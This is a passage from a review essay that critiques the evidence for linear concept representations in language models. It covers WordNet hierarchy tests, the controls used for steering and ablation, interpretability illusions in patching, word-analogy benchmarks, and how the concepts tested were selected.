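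The test with unseen words has a weakness. The word lists include several forms of each noun, such as "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs", and Park and colleagues don't mention keeping these forms together when they split the words into training and test sets. If a noun has four forms and one is in the test set, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. "Dogs" may then score highly because the vector was fitted to "dog", even if the category is arbitrary.

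The effect could be large. Suppose every noun has four forms, any two forms of the same noun have a cosine of 0.5, and different nouns are orthogonal. Unseen words from a meaningless category would then average about 0.5 instead of 0. Shuffling individual tokens separates "dog" from "dogs", so the shuffled baseline would still be 0 and would not reveal the problem. Holding out whole nouns, and shuffling whole nouns in the baseline, would fix this. The categories are probably not an artefact of the split, because the real scores were near 1 and different forms of a word cannot explain why siblings are similar, but the gap between 1 and 0 may overstate the evidence for them.

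### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Even if Gemma's vectors reflect WordNet's categories, the model may have no special way of representing hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose a simpler explanation, that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. They measured this in English Wikipedia with

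M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other and P_i P_j is what it would be if the words were independent. M is 0 for unrelated words and can never exceed 2. On average, it falls with the distance D between two words in the hierarchy approximately as 1.967 × e^(−1.235D). That gives 0.57 for a parent and child and 0.17 for two siblings.

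Word2vec, a 2013 method that predates large language models, learns vectors whose inner products approximate such a table of co-occurrences. Nava and Wyart prove that, for a symmetrical tree, if M depends only on distance and decreases with it, the main axes of variation separate the broadest branches first, then progressively finer ones. In a small tree of organisms, the second axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this pattern across many parts of WordNet, both in word2vec vectors and in Gemma's unembeddings, with or without whitening. The pattern was also stronger than in a strict null that shuffled words only among the positions of a single tree.

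They then repeated Park's test on artificial vectors they built from the fitted curve alone, with no language model involved. Using the same estimator and independent 70% samples, they again found cosines near 0 for true parents and far from 0 for random ones. Unseen members of a category also scored higher than random words, though with more variation than in Gemma.

These artificial vectors are built from WordNet distances, so they contain a hierarchy, as expected. The experiment shows that similarity that declines with distance is enough to pass Park's tests. As in the earlier argument about brain networks, a benchmark should include what is already known, which here is co-occurrence. Park and colleagues' results beat shuffled vectors, but they don't clearly beat this benchmark. The scores for unseen words are still evidence that Gemma learned which words belong together, but not that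 it learned to keep "is an animal" separate from "is a mammal" so that it could change one without the other, which was the reason for predicting right angles.

### Beyond single words

Park's method applies only to a model's last layer and to concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". Its method, linear hierarchical encoding, takes prompts such as "Tokyo is part of" and approximates the model's computation with a linear map from the activation for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer to the activation for "Japan" at a later one. Running the map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations of places.

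They tested four models on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using only relations that each model already answered correctly. They held out whole branches of each hierarchy for testing. For locations, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. This is a much harder test than holding out 30% of a category's words, because none of the test categories appeared in the fitting data.

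In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions identified the correct parent in 75% of cases, compared with 55% for a standard linear classifier, even though the classifier was trained on some of the test data, and 40% for averages of the children's activations. Across the four models, accuracy was 74 to 84% with the true parents and at most 1.8% when the researchers shuffled the parents within each level of the hierarchy. However, the method computes a parent's direction from prompts that also name its children, so information about the child being classified could leak into the direction.

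Sakata and colleagues also edited a place's direct parent and checked its more distant ancestors. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, for example, Tokyo's continent should change to Europe. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits succeeded for the direct parent in 30% of cases and for the continent in 63%. When the old and new parents were in the same continent, the continent stayed correct 85% of the time. The directions evidently carry information about more than one level, but the higher success rate for continents suggests that an edit does not spread up the hierarchy one level at a time.

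This work extends the evidence for linear hierarchies to new layers and kinds of concept, but it doesn't test the right angles. Gangloff (2026) tested them in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, using mathematical concepts, whose definitions determine which concept includes which. For example, every abelian group is a group. A language model wrote separate texts for each concept, so a parent's examples did not contain its child's, and set inclusion could not produce a right angle.

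The right angles did not appear for these concepts, even with Park's estimator. This shows that they are not a general property of concept vectors, but it does not refute the WordNet result, because the study used other models and represented each text by the activation at its last token.

Gangloff also compared each concept's texts with the vectors of other concepts. The scores fell steadily with distance in the hierarchy, but they were no higher for a concept's ancestors than for unrelated concepts at the same distance. Simple word statistics gave the same pattern, which fits Nava and Wyart's account. Yet a probe trained on statements of the form "x is a c" distinguished true statements from near misses, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in one model and 0.98 in a larger one. The activations contained information about which concept includes which,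 but the usual way of averaging texts into a concept vector had lost it.

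## Whether interventions on a direction add independent evidence

Because a probe cannot show that a network uses the information it reads, researchers often add a direction to the activations, or remove it, and measure how the output changes. The argument for treating the result as new evidence has four premises:

1. The researcher fitted the direction to labels, without using the model's output.
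2. Changing the activations along the direction could have left the output unchanged.
3. The method of scoring the output does not depend on the choices that produced the direction.
4. A change of similar size along an unrelated direction would not have had the same effect.

If all four premises are true, a change in the output is evidence that the network's later layers respond to this direction in particular. The direction's fit to the labels could not have guaranteed this. Each premise is false for some published interventions.

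### An intervention that cannot fail

Park and colleagues tested for right angles between WordNet categories and also intervened on Gemma-2B. They scaled the vector for a contrast, such as animal minus plant, and added it to the model's final activation. They then measured the change in the log-odds between pairs of words, one from each category.

By the same formula that led to the prediction of right angles, adding a vector v changes the log-odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by

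v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

Here g(y) is a word's whitened vector. As Park and colleagues point out, the context does not affect the result. Anyone with the word vectors can calculate it without running the model.

| Vector added | Mean change for that contrast (± SD over word pairs) | Contrast inside one category | Mean change (± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
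| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The large changes were close to guaranteed. If each category's vector were the average of its words' vectors, the mean change would be proportional to the distance between the two averages, which cannot be negative. Park and colleagues used a different estimator, but by construction it also gives high scores to the words used to fit each category's vector.

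The small changes are weaker evidence than they appear. The theory requires the odds between every mammal word and every reptile word to stay fixed, but with a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds for a typical pair change by a factor of about 3. After whitening, the vocabulary has variance 1 in every direction, so adding any vector of length one changes the log-odds between two randomly drawn words with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If v has length one, it changes the odds for individual mammal–reptile pairs almost as much as an arbitrary vector changes the odds for arbitrary pairs. Only the average change is near zero, as it usually would be for an unrelated vector.

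Once the projections of the words are known, the result of this intervention has probability 1 under every hypothesis about the model, because the result is the same geometry expressed in log-odds.

An intervention at a middle layer is different because its effect passes through attention and nonlinear steps that the researcher did not fit. Part of the added vector still reaches the last layer directly, because each transformer layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. A researcher can estimate this direct contribution with an inner product, much as in Park's case, and the rest of the effect comes from later computation. But even the direct contribution could have been zero if the direction came from activations on input sentences rather than from the output words' own vectors.

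Middle-layer interventions do sometimes fail. Marks and Tegmark's two truth directions classified statements about equally well in LLaMA-2-13B, yet intervening on one had about six times the effect of intervening on the other. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 post, reports a similar mismatch in Llama-2-7b-chat for how pleasant a situation is. The direction found by logistic regression classified best, at about 83% accuracy, but in later layers it steered the model's text significantly worse than other methods did. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", which needed no training data, was about 78% accurate. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which accurate probes gave directions that did not steer reliably.

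### One description behind the prompts, the questions and the judge

When the output is free text, researchers usually use another language model to score it, which can make the score depend on the same choices as the direction. One example is persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* and follow it with small changes. A person writes a definition of the trait. A language model uses this definition to write pairs of opposing prompts and separate sets of questions for extracting and evaluating the vector. The model under study answers each extraction question under both prompts of each pair, and the vector is the average difference in its activations. Five pairs and 100 questions give 500 differences per layer. A judge then scores the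 steered answers against the same definition of the trait.

The separate evaluation questions rule out an effect that appears only on the questions used for extraction, but they do not separate the trait from whatever else the prompts change. Suppose prompts that ask for flattery also make the answers warmer, and the judge, using the same description of flattery, gives warm answers a high flattery score. A vector for warmth would then pass the test on any number of new questions.

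The vector is also more closely tied to behaviour than the first premise implies. Robertson and colleagues average the activations over the tokens of the model's answers, so the vectors reflect the network's activity while it writes text with the trait. They report that these vectors steer better than vectors taken at the end of the prompt. Steering could still fail, because adding an average difference could produce nonsense or have no effect.

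Some later studies share even more between the two stages. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses the same judge to score the trait and to help produce the paired data for the vector. It also reuses the extraction prompts to tune the vector's strength and to test the vector. A second judge compares the outputs with users' actual preferences, which is a more independent test.

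*PERSONA* (2026) discusses "evaluation circularity". A second company's model and three human experts rescored 20 answers per trait. The humans were not shown the steering strength. The correlations between the AI judges and the humans exceeded 0.87, which is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric as people would. But the humans used the same rubric, so their scores could not reveal a fault in it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also uses held-out questions and checks its judge against people.

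A better solution is to measure an outcome that needs no judge. For directions that represent temperatures, *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) checks whether the target number appears in the steered text. Few traits can be checked so simply. The 2023 post on pleasantness used an existing sentiment classifier, which at least was not based on the researchers' own definition of the concept.

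Choosing the steering strength that scores best biases the reported score upward. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* takes each vector's highest score over up to 15 strengths, and Robertson and colleagues search for the best combination of layer and strength in 50 trials. Suppose the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and each trial averages 100 answers, giving a standard error of 2.5 points. If all 50 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 5.6 points too high on average. Rescoring the chosen setting on new questions would remove this bias.

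However, the search has a good purpose. Robertson and colleagues argue that effective layers differ between concepts, so testing every concept at one fixed layer can make a useful direction look ineffective. A failed intervention at one setting is therefore weak evidence that no effective direction exists.

### Random directions of a comparable size

A large enough change to the activations in any direction will disrupt a network. Researchers can estimate how much of an intervention's effect comes from this disruption alone by making equally large changes in random directions. If the intervention adds a vector, this means adding random vectors of the same length.

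Removal needs a different match. To remove a unit direction v from an activation h, one computes

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Removing a direction v changes the activations more when they vary more along v, so a random direction used as a control should have a similar variance, but most do not. If the variances along the principal axes are λ₁, …, λ_d, the variance along a random direction averages Σλ/d. Along a difference of means fitted to meaningless labels, it is about Σλ²/Σλ. This is larger by a factor of d/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. With 4,096 dimensions and a participation ratio of 50, a direction fitted to noise has about 82 times the variance of a random one, and removing it might do more damage for that reason alone.

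*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) made this comparison by removing random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of network and task, the networks lost at most 0.4% of their accuracy above chance. The amount of variance removed therefore does not explain the larger losses from removing some probe directions.

Jiang also found the opposite problem in a pretrained Mamba model (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), where the probe's direction had on average no more variance than a random direction. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but this is little evidence about whether the model used the information, since the intervention barely changed the activations. The variance was low because Jiang had fitted the probe to coordinates rescaled to equal variance, which is a routine step, and converting the probe's weights back gave the most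 weight to coordinates that hardly varied.

Random directions are also easy to beat, because they aren't fitted to anything. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use a stricter comparison. They take the gradient of a model's prediction error and measure the fraction of its squared length that lies in a concept's subspace, which indicates how sensitive the error is to small changes there. In a d-dimensional space, a random k-dimensional subspace contains k/d of the squared length on average. They divide the measured fraction by k/d, take the logarithm, and subtract the same quantity for a subspace fitted to control labels.

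Across 12 concepts in Pythia-1B, the difference was positive in 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps and in 90% from step 64 onwards. Steering experiments could use a similar control, in which the researcher shuffles the labels, fits a new direction, and scales it to the same length as the real one before adding it.

### Removing a direction without removing the concept

Researchers often remove a probe's direction to test whether the network relies on the concept. They interpret a large fall in accuracy as showing that it does, and no fall as showing that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the removal deleted the information about the concept.

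Jiang tested this assumption on small networks of five types, each with four layers of 128 dimensions. The networks learned to track the parity of a string of bits, a running product of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

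Suppose a network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy. The network's accuracy will fall sharply if its later layers read the first copy and stay the same if they read the second. Either way, the researcher hasn't tested whether the network can perform its task without y, because the second copy is still there.

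Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It removes a probe's direction, fits another probe, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a limit. For parity and permutations, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension eliminated at most 3.9%. A random subspace of 100 dimensions contains on average 78% of the variance in a 128-dimensional layer, so the amount of variance removed is unlikely to explain the difference.

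The results for brackets were less clear, because removing 100 random directions already reduced performance by between 31% and 64%. When only 32 directions were removed, the transformer's performance fell by 83% for the probes' subspace and by 4% for a random one. In one Mamba network trained on parity, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance, yet the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information, which this method does not remove.

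Whether removing one direction is enough also depends on which direction is removed. Projecting out the difference of means makes the two groups' averages equal, so a linear classifier fitted to the same data can do no better than a constant guess. In the 2023 post on pleasantness, this removed most of the linearly readable information, while removing the direction found by logistic regression had no visible effect. Jiang's finding therefore applies more to the weights of trained probes than to differences of means.

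The post also found that the removal overfitted. A new classifier scored about 50% when trained on the examples that had defined the removed direction, but higher when trained on separate ones. Checking a removal on the examples that defined it is another form of double dipping.

Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which layer to intervene on. On the bracket task, several layers tied at exactly 100% accuracy, so the choice of layer depended on how the researcher broke the tie. Removing the direction from small Mamba networks reduced performance by 12 to 14% at one of the tied layers and not at all at the next. In a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

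### Features behind a probe's score and features behind the next word

A network could also compute a readable concept largely by one route and choose its next word by another. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for such routes in Gemma-2-2B in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They used transcoders, which approximate parts of a network with sparse features traceable through the layers. For each prompt, they drew one graph of the features that contributed to a probe's score and another of those that contributed to the most likely next word. They then removed features that appeared in only one graph, or in both.

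| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next word changed | Truth score (41.9 before) | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the features behind the two results are largely non-overlapping. For toxicity, the first two rows support this, but the features that appear in both graphs lowered the probe's score even more than the probe's own features did. For truth, the shared features account for most of the effect. The two results therefore depend on shared features more than the conclusion suggests.

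The design also makes part of the pattern likely in advance, because Palit and colleagues chose each set of features for its estimated contribution to one result and lack of contribution to the other, then measured those two results. The estimates could have been wrong, so the experiment does test the tracing method, but it is weaker evidence about how functions are divided within networks. The next word is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since a representation of toxicity might affect a reply several sentences later.

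### Effects on other concepts

An intervention that changes the intended concept may also change others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and most of the features were informative about only one concept. They set the feature that best matched each label, such as "positive" or "science", to five times its highest normal value, and measured the effect on every label with probes at the final layer.

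Steering generally raised the target, but it also affected unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues divided the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on the labels of all other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. Each sum included about eight other labels, so at a ratio of 0.45, each label moved on average 28% as much as the target. Some individual features had ratios above 1.

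When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). Interactions between features therefore don't explain why steering a single feature changed several concepts. Two features can act independently of each other even when each affects more than one concept.

The size of these side effects is uncertain, because five times the highest normal value is an extreme setting and the final-layer probes may themselves confuse concepts. But a study that scores only the target concept cannot detect side effects. Researchers who find more positive text after steering should also check whether the tense, subject or length has changed.

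### Patching along a path the network does not normally use

Some methods abandon the first premise by fitting the direction to the model's behaviour. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended. Patching gives an activation the value that another input's activation has along the direction. If a and b are the activations for two inputs and v has length one, patching from a into b gives

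b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a search for a direction that changes a model's output when patched can succeed for a misleading reason. The direction may combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and another that could affect later layers but normally stays the same for both inputs. When a researcher patches along their sum, the difference in the first part changes the second, which then affects later layers.

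Their paper illustrates this with a toy network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore x, and normally only the third value contributes to it. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Direction | Hidden values after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third value only, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
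| First and second values, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference between the two activations, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

All three interventions appear equally successful. But the direction in the second row works by setting the second hidden value to 2, and that value is always 0 in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They also criticise the test used to detect illusions, which discards the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the rest still works. Applying the test to the third value alone, which Makelov and colleagues consider a faithful direction, reduces the output from 5 to 1.8, so that direction would also count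 as an illusion.

That calculation depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and they expect this to make the discrepancy larger. In the toy network, however, rescaling restores the output to 5 for both the faithful direction and the suspect one, so the test flags neither. Without rescaling, it flags both. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot separate the two directions here, but the directions still differ in whether they use a path that is active in normal operation.

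The two groups also disagree about evidence from real models. In one experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that encoded which name came first. Patching the direction they found in one of the network's MLP layers (the nonlinear blocks between attention steps) reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by 46.7%. Wu and colleagues reply that patching changed the answer as intended in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A halved gap can mean very little, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also halve it. Wu and colleagues' own search found a direction in the main stream of activations at layer 8 that worked in about 70% of cases.

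In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This intervention is circular in the original sense, because the researchers selected the direction for the effect that the test then measures. Wu and colleagues object that a flexible search could find many directions that produce one desired answer, and they recommend fitting to many examples and testing on others.

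However, held-out examples would not expose the toy network's suspect direction, because patching along it gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Patching along a difference of means is less likely to switch on an unused path, because any part of the activations that stays the same across inputs adds only noise to the difference.

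## From hand-picked concepts to claims about representation in general

An intervention can support the claim that a network uses one direction for one concept, but the linear representation hypothesis is about concepts in general. Most of its support comes from individual cases that researchers chose. Many successes may mean that networks represent nearly everything linearly, or that researchers are good at guessing which concepts are represented that way. Researchers studying word vectors faced this problem a decade ago.

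### Analogies and the barred words

Mikolov and colleagues turned the regularity about kings and queens into a test. To complete "a is to a* as b is to …", a program computes

b + a* − a

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. In the famous examples, "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen", and "Paris" is to "France" as "Tokyo" is to "Japan".

Given a question of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", the standard program is not allowed to answer with any of the three words in the question. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed this rule and found that the program answered with b in 93% of cases and with a* in another 5%. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) found that removing the rule reduced accuracy on the Google analogy test, the usual benchmark, from 74%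 to 21%, with answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain this with some algebra. Suppose every word vector has length one, and write o_a = a* − a and o_b = b* − b for the two offsets. Without the rule, the right answer b* beats b only if

o_a·o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*).

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b, so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must exceed 0.5. This is a demanding standard. In 300 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is about five standard deviations above the average for unrelated isotropic directions, yet a relation with offsets that similar would fail.

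With the rule in place, the program can succeed without any consistent offset. Linzen tried ignoring a and a* and answering with the nearest neighbour of b. This was right for 70% of plurals, because a plural such as "bananas" lies close to its singular. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45%. Over all 14 categories in the test, the full method scored 60% and the nearest neighbour 24%.

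Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from state to city is the offset from city to state with its sign flipped, so a test of consistent offsets should give the same score in both directions. Reversing the questions about American cities and states lowered accuracy from 69% to 17%.

Barring the query's own words from the answers mattered outside the laboratory, because people used analogies to show that word vectors contain stereotypes. A program with this restriction cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …" with "doctor", but it did so when Nissim and colleagues removed the restriction. They also found that researchers reported answers selectively. Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run their queries backwards and still found the stereotypes they were looking for, by choosing from further down the list of answers. In a later version of the same paper, one of the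 reported words ranked 7,172nd on average. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods have detected, but they object that someone who chooses both the question and the answer to report can support almost any claim.

### Forty relations instead of fourteen

The Google test's relations were also unbalanced. Two of its five semantic categories pair capitals with countries, and these supply 57% of the semantic questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS, a larger and more balanced collection. It has 40 relations, ten of each of four types, with 50 word pairs per relation.

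The GloVe vectors that Gladkova and colleagues trained scored 28.5% on this larger collection, against 80.4% on the Google test. A second model, which compresses counts of how often words occur near each other, did well and badly on much the same relations as GloVe. The averages below come from the second model's scores on the individual relations.

| Type of relation | Average accuracy | Best relation | Worst relation |
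|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 45% | Regular plurals and "follow : following", 71% | "following : follows", 20% |
| Encyclopaedic facts | 20% | Capitals, 77% | Animals and their shelters, 0% |
| Dictionary relations | 11% | Opposites such as "up : down", 33% | Members of groups, 0% |
| Derived words | 10% | "create : recreate", 24% | "life : lifeless", 0% |

In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found that the analogy method succeeds mainly when the words in a question are already close to each other and to the answer. The Google test happened to contain the easier relations. Anyone who had tested only capitals and plurals would have concluded that word vectors capture relations in general.

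Vectors that fail on BATS may still contain the relevant information. Rogers and colleagues cite work in which a trained classifier recovered some of the failed relations. Some failures also result from the rule that the program cannot answer with a word from the question. In "snow is to white as sugar is to …", the rule excludes the right answer, "white".

### What a shared direction has to beat

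Researchers can avoid the faults of the analogy test by testing directly whether word pairs with the same relation have similar offsets, but they need to know how much similarity to expect by chance. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, included an early baseline of this kind. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", computed the ten differences, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences varied most. A single direction explained most of the variation. When they repeated the analysis on 1,000 sets of ten random vectors, the share of variation explained fell much more gradually from one direction to the next.

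This baseline repeats the search for the best direction, so it accounts for the fact that some direction always explains the most variation. For ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, the leading component should explain about 13% of the variation, rather than 10%. Word vectors are less evenly spread than random ones, but even with an effective dimension of 50, the figure would be only about 18%. The gender direction therefore explains well above the share expected by chance.

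Fournier and colleagues point out that random vectors are too weak a baseline for some claims. If all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, even the one from France to Beijing. This shared direction separates countries from capitals but does not link each country to its own capital.

Their remedy is to shuffle the second words within a relation, so that France might be paired with Beijing and China with Paris, and measure how often the true offsets are more alike than the shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means the correct pairing makes no difference. They conclude that several standard sets of word vectors encode consistent pairings for some relations in BATS, even though the analogy test is a poor way to detect them.

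### How Park and colleagues chose 27 concepts

The best-known modern study of many concepts is the 2023 paper by Park and colleagues. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, or pairs of output words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, one such pair is "king" and "queen". If the concept is linear, the difference γ("queen") − γ("king") should point the same way as the difference for every other pair.

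They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. Eighteen came from BATS: nine inflections, six derivations, two encyclopaedic relations and one dictionary relation. The pairs for a nineteenth, country⇒capital, came from a separate file. ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for the other eight, which include four pairs of languages, capitalisation, and common versus uncommon words.

For each word pair, Park and colleagues computed the concept's direction from all the other pairs and projected the held-out pair onto it. Leaving out the pair under test prevents the simplest kind of double dipping. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the true pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

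That exception is the only one of the ten dictionary relations in BATS among the concepts tested, although two of the lists by ChatGPT-4 resemble opposites and synonyms. Many of the concepts are inflections, which had worked best with older word vectors. But all six concepts about derived words succeeded, even though that type had done as badly as dictionary relations in the analogy test. Some of the improvement may be due to the easier standard, since a pair only has to align better than random pairs.

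Random pairs are also the kind of baseline that Fournier and colleagues criticised. The average difference over n pairs,

(1/n) Σ [γ(second word) − γ(first word)],

equals the average of the second words minus the average of the first words. It stays exactly the same if someone matches the countries with the wrong capitals. Mismatched pairs would probably align with it nearly as well as the true ones, so the result shows that LLaMA-2 separates countries from capitals and says little about Austria and Vienna. This matters less for male⇒female, where separating the two groups is most of the claim.

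The 27 results also overlap. Six of them are the pairwise contrasts among four verb forms, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". If "adds" differs from "add" by a fixed vector and "adding" differs from "add" by another, the difference between "adds" and "adding" is fixed too. Three of the contrasts therefore largely determine the other three. Likewise, any two of the contrasts among French, German and Spanish determine the third.

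### What single-token pairs leave out

A word has its own unembedding vector only if the model stores it as a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so Park and colleagues could not use it. Of the 50 BATS pairs like "able" and "unable", only five remained. The final counts per concept ranged from four pairs (for "he" and "his") to 63 (for plurals). The surviving words are mostly short and common, and a direction that fits them may not fit rarer words. Tokens shared between languages also add noise to the language concepts. The French word "est", for example, is a token in English words such as "estuary".

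The requirement excludes whole concepts as well as words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example, since no pair of words stands for a true statement and a false one. It also notes that one pair can stand for several concepts at once. Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because the bridge has no natural opposite to pair it with.

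Many concepts that interest safety researchers, such as deception or sycophancy, are properties of whole passages rather than single words. Park and colleagues' results are evidence about grammatical and lexical contrasts that English and neighbouring languages mark with one common word. Claims about truth directions and persona vectors rest on separate studies, which have to be judged on their own evidence.

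### From successes to a rate

Suppose Park and colleagues had drawn 27 concepts at random from a long list and found that all 27 were represented linearly. They could then have concluded with 95% confidence that at least about 87% of the concepts on the list are represented linearly. But they chose the concepts themselves, so no such calculation is possible.

A simple model shows how much the choice can matter. Let w be the number of times likelier a researcher is to choose a given linear concept than a given nonlinear one. Then

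odds of linearity among the chosen concepts = w × odds of linearity in the list.

The chosen concepts gave 26 successes and one failure, so the odds of success among them are 26 to 1. Dividing these odds by w gives an estimate of the odds for the list.

| How much likelier a linear concept is to be chosen (w) | Estimated share of linear concepts in the list |
|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 96% |
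| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 21% |

Nobody knows w, and testing more hand-picked concepts would not reveal it. The table ignores sampling error, which is small compared with the effect of w.

Random sampling sets w to 1 by design. Suppose a researcher publishes a list of several thousand concepts, draws 60 at random, and finds that 50 pass a test fixed in advance. The success rate is p = 50/60, or 83%. With n = 60 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval is

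[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which gives 72% to 91%. This is a less impressive record than 27 out of 27, but it supports a general statement, namely that between about 72% and 91% of the concepts on this list would pass this test in this model. Overlap between concepts, as among the verb forms, doesn't invalidate the interval, because the statement is about the list and the list contains the same overlaps.

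### Concepts have no agreed population

Concepts can't be sampled at random without a list of all concepts, and nobody has one. "Is about an animal" seems to belong on the list and "is about a mammal or a Tuesday" seems not to, but there is no theory for deciding which concepts to include. If the list included every arbitrary grouping of words, almost all of them would fail a test on new examples. GloVe's scores on the Google test and on BATS were far apart, and neither is the true rate for relations in general.

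One reply is to take the concepts from a lexicon compiled for another purpose, because its compilers could not have favoured concepts that happen to be linear in a language model. BATS comes close to this, and the later WordNet study used every category with enough words in the vocabulary. The result still applies only to the concepts in that lexicon, and WordNet has no entries for concepts such as whether the speaker is being sarcastic.

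Researchers can also register their list of concepts before running any tests. This keeps them from quietly dropping the failures, though not from choosing easy concepts. Reporting every failure has a similar benefit and takes less effort. Park and colleagues reported that 26 of 27 concepts passed and named the one that failed, thing⇒part, which hints at where linearity might not hold.

It takes less work to let a sceptic choose the concepts. A sceptic who looks for concepts unlikely to be linear makes w smaller than 1, so the success rate among them will tend to understate the rate for the list. If 20 of a sceptic's 30 concepts passed, that would be better evidence for the general hypothesis than another 27 successes among concepts chosen by a supporter.

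Even with a perfect list of concepts, a rate would depend on which version of the linear representation hypothesis the test addresses. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Lee and colleagues add that the models under study keep changing, unlike the universe that physicists gather evidence about. A rate measured in LLaMA-2 therefore may not hold for its successors.

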